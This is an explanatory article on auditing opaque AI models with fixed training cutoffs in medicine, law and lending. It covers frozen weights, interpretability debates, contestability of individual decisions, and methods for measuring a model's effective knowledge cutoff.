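# Opaque AI models with fixed training cutoffs in high-stakes decisions: auditability and up-to-date knowledge

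## What is an opaque model, and what does a training cutoff fix?

An AI model is opaque when people cannot follow or check how it gets from input to output, because it is too complex, its owner keeps it secret, or both. Many opaque models also have a training cutoff, the date at which their training data end. Hospitals, law firms, lenders and public agencies use models with both limits when making decisions about people. This creates a conflict between two reasonable demands. Someone outside the team that built the model should be able to examine it and vouch for its behaviour, which is easiest if the model stays the same, but the model should also keep up with changes in medicine and law.

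### From training data to frozen weights

Most of the models at issue are neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains for lay readers, the weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its inputs. Language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained mainly to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous collection of text. Nobody enters facts one by one, but a network that gets good at continuing sentences about penicillin learns a good deal about penicillin in the process. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without looking anything up.

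The developer then trains the model further, adjusting the weights so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably, often by rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Once the developer releases the model, the weights no longer change.

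Once training ends, the model answers a user by converting their text into numbers and combining those with its weights, which stay the same. Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them either. *Transformer* describes this as a protection, because hostile users could otherwise train the model to produce racist output, and even well-meaning users could erode its earlier training. Chatbots that seem to remember their users keep notes from past conversations in a separate database, and the model receives these notes as extra text. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write that AI models in use learn "essentially nothing". When such a model no longer suits its surroundings, human experts have to gather new data and build another.

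*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu et al., November 2026) reports a laboratory exception in which a language model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself, without any training procedure, and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the problems were mathematical, and the gain, from 57.2% to 63.8%, came from the best of three edits the model submitted in eight sessions. It withdrew its work in the other five. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Smaller models in the same family made no edit or broke themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication. The preprint itself treats a single training run followed by frozen weights as the norm.

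### What the cutoff date covers

Developers usually publish a cutoff for each model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's technical listing for its most capable model, gives 30 April 2026. If a doctor consulted the model on 30 October 2026, its knowledge age, the time between the cutoff and the moment of use, would be six months. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes both a "training data cutoff", when the data end, and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. In one version of its comparison table, the two dates are the same for one model and five months apart for two others. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that its models may lack information about later events, and lists some whose data end in January 2026 and one whose data end in August 2023. These are all reported cutoffs,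 meaning the developers' own statements, and tests of what a model can state about a particular subject may indicate a different cutoff.

A cutoff limits only parametric knowledge. Whoever runs the model can supply newer material without changing the weights through retrieval, which means fetching documents when a question is asked and giving them to the model along with the question. Researchers at Meta introduced this technique in 2020 as retrieval-augmented generation. A chatbot that searches the web before answering uses it.

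Behaviour can change a good deal under these conditions. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) attached an external memory to frozen models that handled simulated bank customers. After each conversation, the model wrote a short rule into the memory, which it could search later. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24.8% of trials when it could search only the bank's policy documents, and in 39.7% when it could also search rules drawn from corrections. The size of the gain is weak evidence about new cases, because the corrections contained verified solutions to tasks that the model then faced again, and the authors work for the company that makes the memory system. The result is still good evidence that a system can change while the model inside it stays frozen.

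Anyone who tests a model therefore needs to know exactly what "the same model" means. A snapshot is one fixed, identifiable version of a model. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* never to change the weights or configuration behind a given model name; an improved version gets a new name. Some older Claude models also have shorter aliases that point to the most recent snapshot of that version, so a customer using an alias could move to different weights without changing its own software. The promise does not cover the systems around the model, such as the filters that screen for unsafe content or the step that picks each word from the model's probabilities. Anthropic may change these, and it acknowledges that such changes occasionally produce small differences in behaviour. Each snapshot also has a retirement schedule, so a customer cannot count on keeping one permanently.

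### Where opacity comes from

Complexity is the source of opacity that is hardest to remove with money and goodwill. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems partly by whether anyone can read their logic. In a hand-coded system, people write the rules, as they did for the platforms that determine eligibility for public benefits in Florida, Texas and California. In a "glass-box" system, the rules come from data, but an expert can still inspect them. For example, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted factors, to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. An auditor can check each factor to see whether it raises the score.

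Deep neural networks are "black boxes" in this typology because even experts cannot meaningfully inspect what they have learned. Amazon trained a résumé screener on ten years of applications and later scrapped it because it had marked down résumés that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports. The bias was spread across many weak signals, so there was no single rule an auditor could have found and removed. The boundary is gradual, because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, thousands of interlocking hand-written rules or a regression with thousands of variables can also be too complex for a person to follow.

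Trade secrecy can make even a simple model opaque. A lender's scoring formula may be short enough to print on a card, but it is still opaque to applicants if the lender won't show it to them. Disclosing the formula would remove that opacity. Large language models are usually both secret and complex. An outside company trains the model and holds the records of the data, so the agency or hospital that uses it can neither fully inspect nor control what went into it. If the company published every weight, the weights would no longer be secret, but the model would be just as complex.

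Whether someone can understand a model also depends on their training. A caseworker with no statistics may find the Allegheny formula as hard to follow as a neural network. A trained colleague can read the formula, so it is not opaque in the sense used for models that nobody can follow, but that may not help the family with the high score. Language models complicate this because they will produce an explanation for anyone who asks. Rystrøm and colleagues caution that such an explanation may sound persuasive without reflecting the actual basis of the output. Philosophers, lawyers and doctors disagree about whether a decision can be justified at all on these terms.

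### Two ways of ageing

A language model becomes outdated as the world changes from what its training text describes. It then states superseded information, meaning rules, guidelines or facts that were once correct but have since been replaced by newer ones. The mistake is visible in the model's written output, so a person with the current document can in principle catch it.

A predictive model outputs a number or a warning rather than statements of fact, and it goes out of date when the relation between its inputs and the outcome changes. A credit score, for example, estimates how likely a borrower is to default. If a lender trained its score in years of steady employment and a recession follows, the same income and payment history will go with more defaults, and the score will underestimate the risk. A sepsis alert uses a patient's vital signs and laboratory results to estimate whether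 a life-threatening reaction to infection is under way. If the hospital opens a cancer ward, whose patients often have abnormal blood counts for reasons other than infection, the alert may give false alarms because its weights were fitted to the earlier patients.

Dupoux and colleagues use the term "domain mismatch" for the general problem of a model in use receiving data that differ from its training data, with unpredictable results. They argue that a bigger training set cannot remove the mismatch, because real-life data always contain unseen cases and keep changing. The mismatch is harder to notice in a predictive model than in a language model, because there is no current document to check its predictions against, only later outcomes, which may take months or years to arrive. Giving a credit-scoring model a newer guideline doesn't help either, because it doesn't take text as input.

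### When a wrong output does serious harm

A setting is high-stakes if a wrong output can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, rights or livelihood. This depends on how the model is used, since the same language model can draft a wedding speech or check a prescription. A sepsis alert that fails to go off can delay a patient's treatment by hours, and a wrong credit score can lead a lender to refuse a family a mortgage.

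A transparent system can also do serious harm. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a public benefits rule that refuses payments to anyone out of work for more than six months. Everyone can read the rule, but it may still discriminate against women who have taken maternity leave. Their legal example is a real chatbot, MyCity, which New York City launched to guide business owners through local regulations. The city built it on outside companies' models without enough testing on that subject. The chatbot wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. An owner who followed that advice would have broken the law and taken money from workers.

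### A hospital with a frozen model

The managers of a hypothetical hospital want a language model to check the drug, dose and duration of every electronic antibiotic order against current treatment guidelines. The hospital chooses one snapshot of a model, with a reported training cutoff in January. In spring, its pharmacists run 500 past orders through the snapshot and compare the warnings with their own judgement. An outside reviewer examines the results, and the hospital approves that snapshot, by name, for use on the wards.

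In September the guideline committee shortens the standard course for one type of pneumonia from seven days to five. The model's weights still encode the seven-day rule, so it now flags correct five-day orders as too short and lets seven-day orders through. The spring tests still describe the model's behaviour accurately, and repeating them would give much the same results, but the pharmacists would now mark wrong some of the answers they marked right in spring. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, gives the usual case for unchanging weights in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." This is true of how the hospital's model behaves but not of whether its advice is correct, because the guideline has changed.

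The hospital might switch to a newer snapshot whose training data include the September guideline, but the spring tests would then describe a model it no longer runs. If the checker had been hand-coded, a programmer could have changed the seven to a five and shown that every other line was the same as before. A neural network has no single line that holds that number, and nobody can tell by looking whether the update that corrected the pneumonia advice also shifted the advice on doses for patients with kidney failure. Because the model is opaque, the pharmacists have to test it again even after a small change in the guideline. Alternatively, the hospital could keep its snapshot and supply the new guideline through retrieval. The approved weights would stay in place, but the pharmacists tested the model without that document, and its answers would now depend on which passage the software fetched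 and how the model used it.

Auditability and current knowledge conflict because evidence about an opaque model applies to the version tested, while updating its knowledge requires changing that version or what surrounds it. Practitioners outside hospitals face this conflict too. Tablan and colleagues count new evaluation and safety checks among the burdens of every change to a model's weights, and think that many organisations cannot bear these burdens. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, go further and call the loss of certification, rather than computing time, the main drawback of teaching a released model something new. Benchmark reports, integration tests and external sign-offs all refer to one exact set of weights, and the ordinary ways of updating a model produce a different set.

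Liu and colleagues try to get around this with their own method. A compressed model stores each weight as one of a few coarse levels, here sixteen, so a small range of values around each level rounds back to it. Their method adds new facts by changing weights only within those ranges. In nearly all of their runs, rounding the weights again restored the released file bit for bit. They do not claim that the original validation carries over to the updated model, because the new facts change what the model computes. A hospital that used the method could return at any time to the version its reviewer had approved, but it would have no test results for the updated version until it tested that version.

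## Can a decision be justified if nobody can say how the model reached its output?

The pharmacists in the hypothetical hospital approved their antibiotic checker because its warnings agreed well enough with their own judgement on 500 past orders, although none of them could say how the model had arrived at any single warning. Müller (2025) observes in *Deep opacity in AI* that people who ask "why?" about a decision want more than its causes. Someone whose bank has turned down her credit card application wants to hear the reasons and judge whether they were good. Some authors conclude that a model must be interpretable before anyone uses it for such decisions. Others think a record of being right can stand in for reasons, at least for some purposes.

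### The case for models people can read

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, takes the strictest position. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes uses instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. An interpretable model is one whose form the designer restricts so that people can follow it, such as a short list of if-then rules.

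The first of Rudin's two premises is that nobody can rely on the explanations attached to opaque models. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it matched the original in every case, it could replace the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. If it is right in 90% of cases, the user can't tell which 10% it gets wrong. Even if their outputs always matched, the two models might use different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple formula that approximated the scores, found that race played a part in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a score based only on age and history could have produced the same pattern. The COMPAS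 formula is secret, so outsiders can't settle the dispute by reading it.

The second premise is that readable models are usually nearly as accurate as opaque ones. Rudin calls the supposedly necessary trade-off between readability and accuracy a "myth", chiefly for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of arrests. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicted new arrests equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading its models, which exposed mistakes in the data that it could then correct.

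Readable models also make it easier to see what a score leaves out. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Long questionnaires are also likely to contain typing errors. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin derives a burden of proof from these premises, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates: nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. According to the paper, black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. Taken literally, the test is close to impossible to pass. A lender can show that the interpretable models it tried were less accurate, but not that nobody could build one that matches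 the black box. A workable rule could require only a serious, documented attempt to build one. Rudin allows that some field might need a black box, though she had not found such a field in her work on health, criminal justice, energy and finance.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Defenders of opaque models in medicine reply that doctors have never met this standard themselves. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without being sure why it helps. Doctors have also been misled by plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. The defenders conclude that where knowledge of causes is patchy,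 careful testing is better evidence than a plausible mechanism. A hospital that rejects a more accurate model because nobody can explain it will miss diagnoses that the model would have caught.

This conclusion depends on the opaque model being more accurate. If three rules predict as well as 130 factors, choosing the rules sacrifices no accuracy. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large the accuracy gap is for a particular task, which can be measured and may differ between a table of blood results and a scan. The comparison with drugs also implies demanding requirements for a model's developer. Regulators approve a drug for stated conditions after trials on patients, and the defenders similarly want models to be tested against standard care, used only for the tasks tested, and rechecked as clinical practice changes. Accuracy in a trial may still not lead to better health if doctors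 ignore correct warnings that they can't make sense of, or follow wrong ones. A slightly less accurate model could do more good if doctors used it well.

Both critics and defenders of opaque models cite a neural network trained to estimate which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as safer than average because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the score to choose whom to send home would have put them in danger, so the researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight on asthma. Defenders of opaque models answer that the network's prediction was right for patients under normal care, and that the mistake would lie in using it for a different decision. That is true, but somebody has to notice the mistake before patients are harmed. Testing the network's accuracy on past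 records would not have exposed the danger, since the asthma patients in those records had received intensive care. A trial on new patients might have exposed it, at some risk to them. With a readable model, researchers could find the problem by inspecting the weights before using the model on any patient.

### Reliability as a ground for trust

The drug comparison doesn't settle when past success justifies believing the next result. Durán and Formanek (2018) offer a general answer in *Grounds for trust*, developed for computer simulations. They define a process as opaque to a person if she can't access and check every step of its justification. By this standard, nearly all scientific computing is opaque to everyone, because no human could check so many steps in a lifetime. If trust required such checking, scientists would have to stop believing most of their simulations.

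Durán and Formanek instead look for grounds for justification outside the process. Under their "computational reliabilism", a researcher is justified in believing a result when the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence for this can come from comparisons of outputs with known solutions and experimental data, checks on whether a result is merely a by-product of the model's simplifications, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and expert judgement.

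Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the idea to medicine by imagining a program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the program is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that the next dose is right, even though none of them can follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation tools would add much, because each tool is another algorithm that somebody would need grounds to trust. Rudin would agree, but the objection doesn't apply to a model that people can read directly, which needs no second algorithm to explain it. Durán and Jongsma say little about such models, except to wonder whether building them would defeat the purpose of using AI. It would do so only if interpretable models performed much worse.

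The inference from simulations to medical AI is also less secure because programmers of a simulation usually start from explicit equations, whereas a trained network has no such equations to compare it with. Durán and Jongsma accept that some kinds of evidence must be adjusted for AI and others added. They also point out that reliability varies from place to place. Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A hospital that relies on another hospital's test results is therefore assuming that its own patients and practices are similar enough.

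Durán and Jongsma call justified belief "necessary but not sufficient" for action, so even a reliable output does not settle what to do. Their example is an algorithm that predicts late-onset sepsis in premature babies. When it reports a raised risk, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first, but they still have to weigh treating a healthy baby against treating a sick one too late. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They begin with the worries that black boxes prevent accountability and make bias harder to detect. Deliberation like the doctors' can't ease those worries when nobody reviews the output before it becomes a decision,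 as when a lender refuses loans automatically.

### What readability costs in practice

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, measured the accuracy gap on twelve small to medium-sized tabular datasets, most of them medical. One of the opaque methods was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. To find out why a model with 200 trees rates a patient as high-risk, a reviewer may have to trace the same blood measurement through dozens of them. Krishnamoorthy's own method builds "source-disjoint" trees, so each original variable may appear in only one tree. It then sets the weights of all the branches together and drops those that add little. He also tested explainable boosting machines, an established interpretable method that adds up a separate effect for each variable and for selected pairs of variables.

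He measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. He measured readability by counting the criteria (such as "age above 60") that a reviewer would have to read.

| Method | Mean AUC | Conditions in the whole model (mean) | Conditions behind one prediction (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
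| Source-disjoint trees | 0.830 | 72 | 30.0 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.853 | 13,597 | 28.7 |
| XGBoost (opaque) | 0.838 | 1,773 | 279.2 |

The most accurate method on average, the boosting machine, was an interpretable one, which supports Rudin. But it was hard to read as a whole. The median boosting machine had 514 conditions, and one built from a set of brain-wave recordings had more than 145,000, which raised the mean. Source-disjoint trees needed between 9 and 87 times fewer conditions than XGBoost, but they were less accurate than both XGBoost and the boosting machine by a small, statistically significant margin. When Krishnamoorthy applied the one-place-per-variable rule more strictly, mean AUC fell by another 1.8 percentage points. In these data, the trade-off that Rudin disputes appears mainly between models that are easy to read in full and models that are easy to read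 one prediction at a time.

The evidence has limits. Krishnamoorthy was testing his own method, on data sets of between 87 and 11,500 records. One data set was for classifying crabs, and on another, about where to send patients after surgery, all six methods he compared did worse than guessing. He also counted conditions without testing whether reviewers catch more mistakes when they have fewer conditions to read. Still, a lender or hospital working from a table with a few dozen columns can hardly assume that it needs an opaque model.

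### Where the alternatives run out

With free text, however, no list of rules short enough to read can summarise a patient's notes or answer a tenant's question about eviction as well as a language model can. The phrases "history of penicillin allergy" and "no history of penicillin allergy" differ by one word, and a doctor might write either of them in many other ways. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe language models as opaque both in practice and in principle. Rudin's burden of proof is fairly easy to meet for such work, because there is no serious alternative to compare with the language model.

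That doesn't justify using an opaque model for every task that involves text. The hypothetical hospital's electronic orders already hold the drug, dose and duration in separate fields. Ordinary software could compare these with a table of readable guideline rules, and the hospital would struggle to show that it needs a language model for that part. A language model could, however, find the allergy in the doctor's notes and pass it on to these rules. A pharmacist could then check the allergy against the notes and the rule against the guideline. Rudin's grid project had a similar mixture of data, including free-text repair tickets, and its most accurate predictors were still simple models with meaningful features. Dividing the work this way requires somebody to know beforehand which facts to look for, so it fails when the notes contain something important that nobody expected.

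### Justifying the model and challenging one decision

The arguments from reliability concern the use of a model on everyone. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish this from what one person needs to challenge one decision. They use "justification" to mean the case for deploying the model at all, which includes its fairness and legitimacy as well as its reliability. Developers and institutions have to make that case, and the public relies on experts to assess the evidence, much as it does with vaccines. Contestability concerns a past decision about one person. She has to show that something may have gone wrong, usually without training in statistics, and the institution may not want her to find out.

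Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model decides 10,000 applications and gets 95% of them right. That may be better than the staff it replaced, and a good reason to use it, but 500 people still get wrong decisions. The institution can truthfully tell every applicant that the model is right 95% of the time, but that doesn't help any of the 500 show that their own decision was wrong.

Huang and Grote give the example of Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to suffer chronic fatigue. The pattern makes sense in general, because vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. To contest the prediction, he needs to know that his diet drove it and why the usual link fails in his case. An interpretable model would show him that it had linked his diet to fatigue.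 It would still get his case wrong if nobody had recorded the thalassemia, so he also needs a reviewer who will consider facts the model never received.

For opaque models, the standard way to inform people like Yaojun is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the output. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. A program can find such explanations by trying different inputs, without anyone understanding the model. But many of them are true at once. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, brought a discrimination case over a hiring algorithm that used personality tests. He would benefit from learning that a better test result would have got him an interview. The employer might prefer to tell him, perhaps just as truthfully, that more work experience would have done so.

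Ruling out discrimination would take many such statements. A model might treat a white woman and a black man the same as a black woman and still favour white men, so somebody has to test race and sex both separately and together. That takes three comparisons for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows the field. Someone with unlimited questions might infer other people's private information or reconstruct the model. Huang and Grote leave open how much this may reasonably cost.

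A decision is sometimes easy to contest even when the model is completely opaque, because some errors can be found without explaining how the model works. In another of their examples, a bank's system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income, but the bank's record of her finances is out of date. A counterfactual explanation might or might not mention this ratio. Showing Aisha the record and asking her whether it is correct would be simpler and more dependable.

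### Opacity as a choice

Institutions often know more about their decisions than they disclose. Müller calls opacity "shallow" when the party in power could find a justification for the decision if it wanted to, but the affected person isn't given one. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that much of the opacity in automated decisions is deliberate. They treat lenders, employers and agencies as agents who act, to varying degrees, on behalf of the public. These agents may put their own interests first, and secrecy makes this harder to detect. The institutions usually defend secrecy by saying that applicants would otherwise "game" the system, or that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both dangers can be real, but don't think courts or regulators should take an institution's word for them. Rudin adds that companies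 can have a commercial motive for opacity, because one that charges for every prediction would struggle to sell a model that is just a list of three rules.

Cofone and Strandburg's remedy starts with error rates, which an institution can disclose without revealing how its model works. If a lender's model wrongly refuses many reliable borrowers but hardly ever approves an unreliable one, or makes far more mistakes about one social group than another, the lender would have to explain the pattern or disclose more. It might, for instance, have to describe the training data to a regulator without revealing it to competitors. They apply this to language models as well, arguing that people can describe much of a model's data and design even if nobody can follow its calculations. But error rates can be hard to obtain, because a lender doesn't learn which of the people it refused would have repaid.

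This weakens a common use of the argument from reliability. Durán and Formanek start from the limits of the human mind, which excuse a hospital that can't trace an output through billions of weights, but not one that refuses to say which snapshot of the model it runs, what patient data it gave the model, or how often the model was wrong last year.

### Why a track record expires

Even an institution that publishes everything has to rely on past tests. Huang and Grote give the usual conditions for a test to predict later performance: the test must be large enough, and the cases the model is used on must resemble the test cases. For a model that states rules or facts, the correct answers must also stay the same. If they change, the effect on performance can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

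Suppose a share *d* of the tested answers has changed since the test. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on the questions whose answers are unchanged, and *b* its accuracy on the changed ones, marked against the new answers. The unchanged questions make up a share 1 − *d* of the total, and the model gets a fraction *a* of them right. It gets a fraction *b* of the others right. Adding the two parts gives

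expected accuracy = *a*(1 − *d*) + *bd*.

In an invented example, the hospital's antibiotic checker has *a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.08. Its expected accuracy is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.882. In 1,000 orders, the model gets 46 of the 920 under unchanged guidance wrong, and 72 of the 80 under new guidance. The total is 118 errors, against 50 if the guidelines had stayed the same. *b* can be above zero because a frozen model may be right by accident, or its training text may have already discussed the coming change.

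The model is as accurate as before on most orders, but it is wrong on nine in ten of those that the new guidance affects. A manager who saw only the overall fall from 95% to 88.2% might think it had become slightly worse at everything. If the change concerns pneumonia, nearly all the additional errors affect pneumonia patients. These errors are also in the same direction, so a second opinion from the same model won't catch them.

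The formula also shows how long an approval can last. Accuracy falls by *d*(*a* − *b*), which here means 0.85 percentage points for every 1% of answers that change. If the hospital required at least 90% accuracy, its approval would lapse once about 5.9% of the answers had changed. If 1% of the answers changed each month, a rate that is also invented, that would happen in the sixth month.

To use the formula, the hospital has to weight *d* by how often each question comes up. If just one guideline out of a hundred is revised, but it governs a fifth of all antibiotic orders, *d* is 0.20 and expected accuracy drops to 0.78. The hospital would miss this drop if it reran the spring tests without updating the answer key. The actual drop in accuracy on recent knowledge varies by subject and has to be measured.

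Cases for a credit score or a sepsis alert can't be divided neatly into changed and unchanged items, because a shift in how inputs relate to outcomes affects many cases at once and lowers *a* itself. The practical consequence is similar, since accuracy measured on last year's borrowers may not hold for this year's.

Interpretable models also go out of date, but a pharmacist can find and correct the outdated line in a list of rules. Frequently replacing an opaque model keeps *d* small, but Wood and Rebera warn that when developers retrain systems every few weeks or months, a new version may make the old one obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it. Reliabilists base their trust partly on a model's history of success, and a hospital that changes models every few months gives each version little time to build that history.

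## How old is a model's knowledge, and how can one tell?

The hospital's antibiotic checker has a reported cutoff in January, but its answers may not reflect every guideline published before then. The training data can contain both old and new versions of the same guideline, and the model may have learned the old one better. A model's effective cutoff is the date up to which tests show that it has knowledge of a given subject or source. The same model can have different effective cutoffs for tax law, pneumonia and share prices.

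### Which version of a page fits best?

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, proposed finding a model's effective cutoff by measuring how well it predicts versions of the same text from different dates. They used monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023.

Their measure was perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each successive word fragment in a text, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities:

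perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Perplexity is 10 if the model gives every fragment of a text a probability of 1/10, and 5 if it gives every fragment 1/5. A lower number means a better fit, and a model usually fits a text better if its training data contained that text or near copies of it.

Cheng and colleagues ran the first 512 fragments of each version through the model. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The low point is not always sharp, so they advise treating the cutoff as a range of dates. They found about the same cutoff when they used only 100 pages instead of all of them, and when they used smaller models with the same training data.

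Three older models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. They fitted the March 2020 versions best, as their documentation would suggest. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but that model fitted versions from mid-2019 best, almost four years earlier. A model trained only on a dataset called RefinedWeb fitted Wikipedia best as it stood around January 2020, even though the dataset's makers had left out every page on Wikipedia's own site. The dataset still contained Wikipedia text because other websites had copied the articles.

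To explain the mismatches, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion fragments of training data for text resembling the Wikipedia pages and matched each result to the closest monthly version. They found two causes, the first of which is old text in new web crawls. Most of these developers relied on Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly copies large parts of the web. A 2023 crawl can therefore include copies of Wikipedia articles that are still online but haven't been updated since 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023.

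The second cause is faulty removal of duplicates. Software that deletes repeated text can miss copies that differ only in their spacing or citation numbers, so an old version may appear many times in the training data and the newest only once. Stricter removal doesn't necessarily help. The Pile deliberately included its 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A model trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff, because older copies from the web made up a larger share of the data.

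Clinical guidelines probably have the same problem, though Cheng and colleagues did not test any. A guideline revised a month before the cutoff might appear in the training data only a few times, while the version it replaced appears in years of lecture notes, hospital protocols and patient leaflets. A hospital's model could then give superseded advice even though the revision came before the model's reported cutoff.

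How well a model fits the wording of a page is also only indirect evidence of the answers it will give. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested answers directly in small models whose training data end around 2023, using 18 facts whose correct answer depends on the year and phrasing each question in three ways. The same model gave some current answers and some that had been true only in earlier years. Even "the effective cutoff for Wikipedia" is therefore an average over facts of different ages.

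### Finding where correct answers stop

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) points out that the perplexity method works only on open models, because it needs the probability of every word fragment. The paper's own test needs only a model's answers, so a customer can run it on a model whose inner workings a company keeps secret.

They started with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. People then chose the 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, rejecting questions about scheduled events such as the date of Cinco de Mayo. One of the chosen questions is "Who was shot dead outside a New York hotel in December 2024?" The model being tested is instructed to reply "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. A second language model compares each reply with the correct answer and scores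 it 0, 1 or 2. Its scores agreed closely with those of two human graders on a sample of 500 questions.

The next step is to put the scores in order of event date and look for sudden drops. A standard algorithm divides the timeline into segments so that the scores within each segment stay close to their average. It penalizes each extra division, which stops it from treating a few unlucky answers as a break. A model can have more than one break, or none.

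A model's scores can drop on questions about later events even if its training data contained the answers, because developers often train models to decline questions about events after a declared date. Pęzik and colleagues therefore also counted refusals. xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 points out of 2 until late 2024, after which its scores fell and its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. The break matches xAI's declared cutoff of November 2024, so in this case the refusals seem to coincide with a lack of knowledge.

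Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell twice, from 1.25 for events up to February 2023 to 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and to 0.05 for later events. Its refusal rate rose from 29% to 47% and then 95% over the same periods. Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025 fits the second drop well, but it doesn't show that the model was already much weaker on events from 2024 than on those from 2022. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with this pattern had one large round of training on data up to early 2023 and a more limited one later.

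Their results give a reason for caution about this explanation, because more than a dozen models from nine companies have a break in that same month, February 2023. So many developers are unlikely to have independently ended a round of training then. They may have used the same web data, or the questions about later events may be harder. The last break before a model's scores collapse is better evidence of where its knowledge ends than the earlier breaks are.

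| Model | Developer's date | Date the model gave when asked | Breaks in its scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | autumn 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
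| gpt-oss-120b | June 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The three dates agree for GPT-4o, so a developer's date can be accurate. They disagree most for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. Pęzik and colleagues give its declared cutoff as July 2024, but OpenAI's technical listing, *gpt-oss-120b*, has 1 June 2024, and *gpt-oss*, OpenAI's document on the model's training and safety tests, also has June. The scores fell about nine months before OpenAI's June date, and the model, when asked, gave a date nearly three years before it.

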